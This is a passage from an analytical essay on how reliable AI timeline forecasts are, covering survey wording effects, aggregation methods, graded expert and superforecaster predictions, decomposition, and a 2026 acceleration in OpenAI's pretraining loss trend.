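ESPAI also tests a smaller change. Half of the respondents name the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half give the chance that it happens within certain numbers of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers for 2023 before any processing:

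| Question | People who named years | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% within 40 years, 50% within 70, 90% within 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The wait until there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task doubles from 20 years to 40 when researchers are asked for probabilities instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues found the same doubling after processing the answers, from 17 years to 34, and asking for probabilities gave systematically later dates in all three survey rounds. The two sets of answers are closer for occupations, at least for the 10% chance, where they differ by only ten years.

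Narrower questions can also get inconsistent answers. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Yet when it asked others for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of them named 2043 or an earlier year.

This contradiction is harder to excuse than the one between tasks and occupations, because both halves of the respondents read the same definition. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, thinks that most respondents made up an answer on the spot. Many had built a vision program or helped a robot arm assemble cars, and may never have considered when human-level AI would arrive. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human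 AI, and the survey takes about 15 minutes. Nobody has shown whether the two halves would agree if they had a week to think.

In 2023, 206 of 2,752 people (7%) contradicted themselves at least once by giving probabilities that fell over time, such as 50% within ten years but 30% within twenty. Some probably misunderstood the question and divided 100% between the dates. Grace and colleagues removed these answers, which made up about 3% of the total. Most AI researchers therefore answer a single question coherently, but they are less consistent across questions.

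An older poll hints at inconsistency within individuals as well as between groups. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, 41% of voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. On the same day, according to Müller and Bostrom, only 14% said people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. The first question had 123 voters and the second had 110, a difference that seems too small to explain the gap, though "every aspect" may include more than thought.

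The largest wording effect on record concerns estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. In a separate study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. People gave much lower figures when they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that it may not apply to people with more mathematical training.

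LEAP has had problems with wording too. In an early wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists to predict how the panel would later judge which of three scenarios best matched events, and then reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. But a panellist could expect 30% of colleagues to choose a scenario and still give it a different probability. The blogger titotal described the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute revised its report. The institute's page on wave 8 also defines AGI in two ways. In the main text, a system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile, while in a footnote it must beat the top human performance.

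### The same questions a year later

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the forecast date for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for when they could do every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Revising a forecast in response to news isn't inconsistent, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. AI Impacts also invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample, so the change of sample probably explains little of the shift.

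The changes from 2016 to 2022 are more suspicious, because the forecast date for AI to do every task moved one year earlier while the date for every occupation moved 28 years later. No plausible news about AI would cause both changes. The answers about occupations seem unstable even when the wording stays the same.

Forecasts for narrow milestones were much steadier. AI Impacts asked about 32 of them in the same words in 2022 and 2023, and AI researchers as a group gave nearly the same dates both times. The date for a 50% chance moved earlier by an average of one year, with a standard deviation of two years.

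However, a shared habit can also produce steady answers. Alexander discusses "Platt's Law", which holds that people always put transformative AI about 30 years away. He compared the milestone dates researchers gave in 2016 and 2022. The dates would have moved by six years if researchers had always predicted the same wait, and not at all if they had kept to their original forecasts. The median movement was three years. The date by which AI could do every task stayed at about 2060, so the wait fell from 45 years to 38, contrary to the law.

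### Do the most distinguished researchers answer differently?

If knowledge of AI improved these predictions, one might expect leading researchers to answer differently from other respondents. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the most cited authors gave a median of 2050, the same as the members of the Greek association. This is a weak test because one group had only 29 respondents and the other 26. In the 2023 ESPAI, seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were, but that question was not about timelines.

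In all three rounds, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected machines to manage every task significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Where someone studied is presumably not evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, so at least one group's dates must reflect something other than evidence about AI. Researchers who had studied in Asia were also only 84% as likely to respond as the average person, so AI Impacts infers that an unbiased sample would have given a somewhat earlier date.

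Inviting a different kind of person can change the date more. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters who took part in its 2025 exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This definition excludes physical work, which explains some of the difference from ESPAI, but people who seek out a survey about AI progress are also likely to be unusual.

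### How answers become one date

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts combine thousands of these pairs into one curve. The survey's forecast of 2047 comes from that curve and may not have been any respondent's own answer. Adamczewski examined the steps used to produce the curve.

The first step is to draw a smooth curve through each person's three points. AI Impacts had used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, which can match two points exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Adamczewski switched to more flexible curves that pass through every point. These clearly fit individual answers better but barely changed the combined result.

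The next step is to combine the curves. Averaging the years doesn't work, because AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years, and one such answer among 400 adds 250,000 years to the mean. AI Impacts instead averaged the probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took their median. If five people give a milestone chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 80% and 97% by 2060, the mean is 37% and the median is 5%. The two high answers raise the mean, but the median would still be 5% if both had been 6%. Opinions on full automation were divided like this, with one large cluster of respondents near 0% for 2100 and another near 100%.

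Adamczewski also pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight, on the view that they are two wordings of one question.

| Version of the 2023 results | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

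The new headline date of 2073 comes mostly from pooling the questions about tasks and occupations. When Adamczewski kept the questions apart, the new method gave nearly the same 50% dates as the old one. Taking the median has more effect on the spread. The range from a 20% to an 80% chance is 55 years in the pooled version, compared with 79 years for tasks alone and almost 800 for occupations, even though no respondent had become more certain. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice.

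Pooling corrects a bias in which date readers see. Of seven articles that cited the 2023 survey and gave at least one of the two dates, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. But a single pooled date of 2073 hides the contradiction between the two. Adamczewski recommends reporting at least two points on the curve, and preferably how much respondents disagree. For example, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

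### What averaging can fix

AI Impacts accepts that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable", but adds that the group's combined judgment might still be good. This defence is reasonable if the errors are random, since hurried guesses that are too early largely cancel out those that are too late.

Noise can't explain the effects of wording, however. With hundreds of people in each group, careless answers alone would leave the two averages within a few years of each other, but asking for probabilities moved the date for every task by 17 years. The wording must have shifted many people's answers in the same direction, and surveying more people would only measure that shift more precisely. Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower confidence band around their 2023 curve reflects the larger sample, not closer agreement among respondents.

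Mixing the two wordings, as ESPAI does, removes the bias only if they shift forecasts by equal amounts in opposite directions. If one wording makes forecasts 15 years too late and the other makes them 5 years too early, an equal mixture is still 5 years too late. If AI researchers all share a mistaken assumption about what remains to be done, the answers to every wording will share that error, and comparing them won't reveal it.

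## How accurate have AI experts been on questions that are now settled?

Two predictions follow from Shanteau's account, and both can be tested before human-level AI exists. Experts should do better on short-range, well-defined, recurring questions than on distant, one-off ones. Specialists should also have little advantage over other careful forecasters where feedback is poor. Since 2016, AI researchers have given dates and probabilities for many smaller milestones, such as test scores and computer games, and some of those forecasts can now be checked.

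### Thirty-two milestones

Besides human-level AI, the 2016 ESPAI covered 32 narrow milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In 2023 Alexander compared the 352 respondents' median dates with what AI could do by then, and counted six dates that were too early and six that were too late. The researchers predicted the right year for a high school history essay (2023) and for poker good enough to win the World Series (2019). Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, was still unmet at the date by which they had been 90% sure AI would reach it.

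Grading like this takes a lot of judgment, because it's often unclear when AI first did something "as well as a human". The dates in Alexander's table give a slightly different count from his. Six milestones came early, three came late (one by only half a year) and five more were overdue. Two of the early ones, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model from a video, have dates in his table for the 2016 survey but count as unmet in his table for the 2022 survey. Without them, four were early and eight late, so the researchers look slightly too optimistic. But twelve coin tosses would split at least that unevenly nearly 40% of the time.

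The 2022 survey used the same wording, but its forecasts were far less accurate. By the time Alexander graded it, nine milestones had happened, all before the median forecast date. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

Part of this was inevitable, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. Nobody grading it in 2023 could have found a forecast that was too early. Three of the nine milestones had already happened when the researchers answered. For instance, the program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. Perhaps respondents assumed that a survey about the future would include only milestones that hadn't happened yet. If they didn't know about these results, then feedback available in their own field hadn't reached them.

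The other six are harder to excuse. ChatGPT met five of them about three months after the survey closed, while the median forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years. If the researchers' 10% dates had been well calibrated, about three of the 29 milestones still open would have been met before those dates in total, but at least five were met that early within about a year. Because a single product met five of them, however, those five are closer to one surprise than to five separate surprises.

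The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would meet the milestones. Alexander gives a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to meet each milestone and how soon it did. They expected AI to meet the Angry Birds milestone first, but it still hadn't done so in 2023.

The experts' largest errors were in mathematics. Their median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 one. AI solved hundreds of open problems in autumn 2026, so those dates look at least 40 and 11 years too late. AI Impacts has also published results from its December 2024 round, which had more than 1,000 respondents. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem, as about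 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey.

This fits Shanteau's account, since a famous open problem is almost the opposite of a repetitive task. But anyone looking for a spectacular mistake would pick this example.

### Experts against superforecasters

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest to forecast AI performance on two benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Progress was much faster than the forecasters expected. He ran another contest for 2023, and the forecasters underestimated progress again.

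Two later reviews agree that the errors underestimated progress but disagree about who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) holds that experts underpredicted progress even more than the forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts Steinhardt's own forecasts and the Metaculus crowd's among the best calibrated, and those of superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind furthest below the results. It adds that machine learning researchers improved in the second year while the superforecasters stayed too low. The second review is more specific about the groups, and if it is right, a year of feedback helped the specialists but did little for the generalists.

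The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a cleaner comparison because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions under the same rules. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields refined their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

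By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| AI result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
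| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were less accurate on every question. This appears to favor expertise, but few AI specialists took part. Nine answered the tournament's question about the date of "advanced AI", and five answered one about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, changing two or three people could have changed the experts' figures substantially.

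The tournament's questions about climate technology also suggest that the AI experts may have been more accurate because they were optimistic about technology in general, rather than because they had special knowledge of language models. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts in that field expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture.

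Across all the settled questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Tetlock found a similar pattern with political experts.

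The XPT also reproduced Tetlock's finding that individual forecasters fail to beat simple rules, in this case one assuming that nothing would change and another extending the current trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both favour simple rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the trend line.

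The Metaculus crowd has done better against a different rule. Alexander reports that the forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the crowd's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. The crowd beat the rule by 1.25 points on questions in general and by 0.88 points, about 30% less, on the 56 questions about AI. AI may be harder to forecast than most things, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

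Professional forecasters and the best AI systems finished almost level in the summer 2026 contest, but Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. This result is evidence only about short-range questions.

### Forecasts one year ahead

If short range and quick feedback help, forecasts for the end of the following year should be fairly good. The best test so far is a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with the outcomes:

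| Question | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
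| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on benchmarks. Two of their medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high, in a year when some of the scores more than doubled. Those who answered late had an easier job, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record to 24% soon after the survey opened. The forecasters did worse on questions beyond benchmarks, where they had less data to extrapolate from. They expected about half the revenue that the companies had by the end of the year, and several times more public concern than there was.

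These 421 people weren't typical AI researchers. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who expected such rapid progress would naturally do well in a year when progress was fast.

The panel in LEAP is broader, and its first results are worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts that panellists made between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the forecast for 2030, within weeks of the survey closing.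 Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%.

However, the benchmark has only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. The best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast amounted to about two problems for 2026 and about five for 2030. GPT-5.2 therefore beat the 2026 forecast by about three problems, and it's easy for a forecast to be off by that few.

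Other LEAP forecasts were also too low. Todd, a panellist, forecast that the record score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. The record was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists thought that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd found that the experts underestimated the pace of progress, and that the superforecasters and the public underestimated it even more.

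Todd isn't a neutral judge. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. He does grade his own forecasts harshly. In both of his clear misses on the panel, he expected progress to be much slower than it was, and he had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

Scoring these questions before their deadlines is also biased towards finding forecasts that were too slow, because a benchmark record can rise but can't fall. A forecast for December 2026 can turn out to be too low in March, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. The forecasts for the end of 2025 avoid this problem because their deadline has passed. They still tend to be too slow, but much less so.

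The evidence for Shanteau's first prediction is mixed. The one-year benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey were good, and the forecasts made decades ahead in mathematics were very poor, but different people made them about different things. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the same experts forecast results for the next year and for five years ahead, and both forecasts proved too low almost immediately.

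The evidence fits the second prediction better. Specialists had no clear advantage across the whole XPT, though they did have one on AI benchmarks. Shanteau's account allows for that exception because benchmarks give quick and unambiguous feedback.

### From too soon to too late

The famous early predictions of human-level AI gave dates that proved too early. Since about 2020, forecasters have typically made the opposite mistake. Steinhardt's forecasters, the researchers in the 2022 ESPAI, both groups in the XPT and most of the LEAP panel all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

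Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over most AI research, predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by the middle of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the actual figure as 74.5%. Todd estimates that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario, which still makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. Todd also found that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

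Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Most of the LEAP panel expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one.

Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated how benchmark scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the step that takes a score from 2% to 4% later takes it from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who naturally read the first step as a gain of two points will expect only 12% after 10%, and their forecasts will be too low year after year until the score gets near 100%.

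EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Shared bias among experts is a bigger problem for someone using a survey than disagreement is. Averaging the forecasts removes much of the scatter, but if they are all about ten years too late, the average will be too.

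Readers can also see disagreement among forecasters and allow for it, but an error that most forecasters share looks like consensus. In the XPT, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% over the four months, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. Someone comparing only the spreads might well have trusted the superforecasters more, but their forecasts on the AI benchmarks were less accurate than the experts'.

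Experts' errors have not always run in the same direction, so a planner can't reliably correct for them. Someone who had studied the failed predictions of the twentieth century might have moved the 2022 respondents' milestone dates a few years later to allow for optimism, which would have made them less accurate. Today a planner might be tempted to move every date earlier. That would have improved most of the benchmark forecasts since 2021, but it would fail if progress slowed.

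### Counting the surprises

The four AI results in the XPT are related, because a better language model tends to score higher on mathematics, exams and reading together. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. If the results always came together or not at all, the chance would be as high as 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the experts'. The actual chance implied by each group's forecasts lies somewhere between these extremes. The superforecasters were still badly wrong, but a single mistake about how fast language models would improve may have affected all four of their forecasts.

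Nearly all the settled questions come from a period of about five years in which companies invested heavily in one kind of AI and it kept improving. We don't know how accurate the same forecasters would be in a slump.

It is also unclear whether skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI split respondents to the 2025 survey into those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group gave higher benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with the second doing slightly better by a margin that could be chance. A year of benchmark results therefore couldn't show which group's dates were more believable.

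One reason is that two people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how much rising benchmark scores show progress towards AI that can do everything people do. The problems in the benchmark RE-Bench, for example, are tidy and give quick results, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Erdil could therefore predict every benchmark correctly for the next five years and still be wrong about the date of AGI by decades, or he could be wrong about the benchmarks and right about the date.

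The XPT's organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-range questions to decide whose long-range views to trust. They found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks from AI and other threats. Because those estimates concerned catastrophe, the result doesn't directly test forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, but it doesn't support using short-range accuracy to pick the best timeline forecasters.

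The tournament's next large batch of questions is due to be settled in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%.

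## Can forecasters change the task so that skill becomes possible?

Armstrong and colleagues thought forecasters could do this, up to a point. They applied Shanteau's table to single forecasts as well as to whole fields, so a researcher in a field with poor conditions can still choose a better way of working. Their main advice was to break the problem down as far as possible and combine the pieces in a simple model. They also wanted forecasters to tie distant predictions to nearer ones that people can check. Risk analysts go further by testing experts on questions with known answers and giving the best performers more weight.

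### Splitting the question

A forecaster can estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI by guessing the total, or by multiplying three estimates: how many calculations a human brain performs per second, how many seconds of experience a person needs to become competent, and how many times more experience a machine needs than a person.

Errors in multiplied numbers are easiest to follow on a logarithmic scale. An error of 1.0 in the natural logarithm means being wrong by a factor of about 2.7, and an error of 0.5 means a factor of about 1.6. Suppose the direct guess has a typical error of 1.0 and each of the three estimates has a typical error of 0.5. If the three errors are independent, their squares add up, and the error of the product is

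√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.87

The forecaster is now typically wrong by a factor of 2.4 instead of 2.7, which is a modest gain for three times the work. But the errors may not be independent. Someone who underrates how hard intelligence is will probably set all three numbers too low. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, each of the three pairs adds another 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the root:

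√(0.75 + 0.75) ≈ 1.22

That error is a factor of 3.4, which is worse than the direct guess. In this example, the advantage of splitting disappears once the correlation reaches one sixth. Adding more pieces doesn't help unless each piece also becomes easier to estimate. Four independent pieces with an error of 0.5 each give the same total error as the direct guess, and five give a larger one.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps can also mislead forecasters. Suppose human-level AI requires five advances, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance of arriving by 2040. Multiplying these gives a 33% chance of all five, which is right only if the advances are independent. If money drives all five, so that they arrive together or not at all, the chance is 80%. Forecasters who list many steps and ignore the connections between them will therefore tend to predict human-level AI too late.

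The 1956 Dartmouth conference provides an example of correlated errors. Armstrong and colleagues describe its research plan as well decomposed. The organisers treated language, abstraction and other abilities as separate problems, sketched simple models of some of them, and pointed to earlier work that had succeeded. Every part turned out to be much harder than they thought. Computers could already do calculations that only very impressive people could manage, so the organisers had no particular reason to expect trouble with parsing an English sentence, which any child can do. They assumed that tasks are about as hard for machines as for people, and this made all of their estimates too optimistic.

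Armstrong and colleagues recommended decomposition because it appears in Shanteau's table, not because anyone had compared split and unsplit forecasts of new technology. The table shows that experts do well in professions whose problems are easy to divide into parts, which doesn't mean that forecasters gain much by splitting a problem that isn't. Even if splitting doesn't improve accuracy, it shows where forecasters disagree. Two forecasters who predict 2035 and 2070 may discover that they agree about computer chips and differ only about how efficiently machines learn, so they know what to investigate.

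### Letting a model make the forecast

Armstrong and colleagues say that where experts fail, asking them to design a simple model and then using the model often gives better results. They cite a 2000 review by Grove and four other researchers. Kahneman and Klein report that the review covered 136 studies comparing human judgment with mechanical prediction, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Mechanical prediction was more accurate in 63 studies, people were more accurate in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

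Much of the advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from a personality test with 11 scales. He worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each scale and built a formula to imitate each clinician. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the person it imitated. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, so Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians applied their own rules inconsistently.

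A researcher could try this with AI timelines by estimating when human-level AI would arrive under a hundred imagined combinations of funding, chip speed and research progress. An analyst would then fit a formula to the answers. The formula should remove some of the carelessness in hurried survey responses, but it would repeat any mistake the researcher makes consistently. Asking AI researchers for probabilities instead of years moved their dates by 17 years, and formulas fitted to the two sets of answers would preserve that gap.

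Most of the tasks in Grove's review were also unlike predicting when human-level AI will arrive. They included predicting college grades, throat infections and job turnover, where thousands of new cases appear every year. The review left out studies of outcomes that don't involve people, such as the weather. Kahneman and Klein accept that an algorithm needs fairly strict conditions, and they list five, of which models of AI timelines clearly meet only one.

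| What an algorithm needs | Models of AI timelines in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confidence that the list of variables is adequate | Poor: important variables have appeared late |
| A reliable and measurable criterion | Mixed: good for some abilities, missing for human-level AI |
| A body of similar cases | Absent: human-level AI has no precedents |
| Benefits that justify the cost | Good: models are cheap compared with the decisions they inform |
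| Little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete | Poor: trends have shifted within months |

On the second requirement, the best-known measure is METR's software benchmark, whose task lengths METR calls time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treats all tenfold steps as equal will misjudge the pace of AI progress.

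The trend seems more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error has less effect on forecast dates when growth is fast. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date on which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months. It is harder to decide which horizon, if any, amounts to human-level AI. Measurement may also get worse. The title of a November 2026 report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that these capabilities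 "are getting harder to measure".

Some forecasters have looked for similar cases in history. The economist Robin Hanson argued that humanity has gone through a series of radical transformations, in brain size, hunting, agriculture and industry, and that we can use their timing to predict the next one. Armstrong and colleagues proposed testing models like this with a "counterfactual resiliency check", which means imagining that history had gone slightly differently and considering whether the pattern would still hold. The ancient Greeks might plausibly have started an industrial revolution, or Europe might have had no large coal reserves and started one much later. If the dates could so easily have been different, they are a weak basis for predicting the next one. Moore's law does better on this check, because it's hard to think of small changes to recent history that would have broken it,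 provided that free markets survived.

A weakness of the check is that people have to judge imaginary histories, and nobody can tell them whether they judged well. Still, it leads them to ask what has kept a trend line straight so far, which is the right question about any trend line.

### A trend that broke in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the trend in pretraining loss, one of the most closely watched trends in AI. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress on this one measure is key to understanding progress in AI as a whole.

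*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. From 2022 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

A forecaster in January 2026 would have had more than three years of data showing a steady trend. Extending that trend would have led them to predict that a further fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years. At the new rate, it takes less than eight months. The forecaster could have done everything correctly and still have been wrong by almost four years about a quantity that OpenAI can measure precisely.

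The size of the change is less certain than a figure like 7.1 suggests. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, says METR now estimates a speed-up of between four and ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

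The reason for the break matters more to a forecaster than its exact size. One possibility is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, in which case the new pace may continue or even increase. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation. It says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released two years of research gains at once around March 2026, with plenty of unused computing power to apply them to. If so, the company was catching up, and the pace should drop once it has done so. Both explanations fit the same data, so the forecaster has to choose between them using the judgment that the model was supposed to replace.

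Anyone who had applied the resiliency check to the old line in 2025 might have been suspicious of it. If gw is right, the line was nearly flat because of difficulties at one company, OpenAI, and could easily have been steeper if OpenAI had solved them sooner.

The first requirement, an adequate list of variables, is also a problem here. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Techkoll reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved what models could do while barely changing their loss. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three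 years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. Someone who tracked only loss would have thought that AI made no progress from 2023 to 2025.

Broader measures have also departed from their earlier trends, at other times. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up compared with a straight line fitted from 2023 onward. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. According to Techkoll, METR sees no break in its own index or Epoch AI's to match the one in OpenAI's loss in 2026. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output when working on a problem, which affects their scores on those indexes but not the loss.

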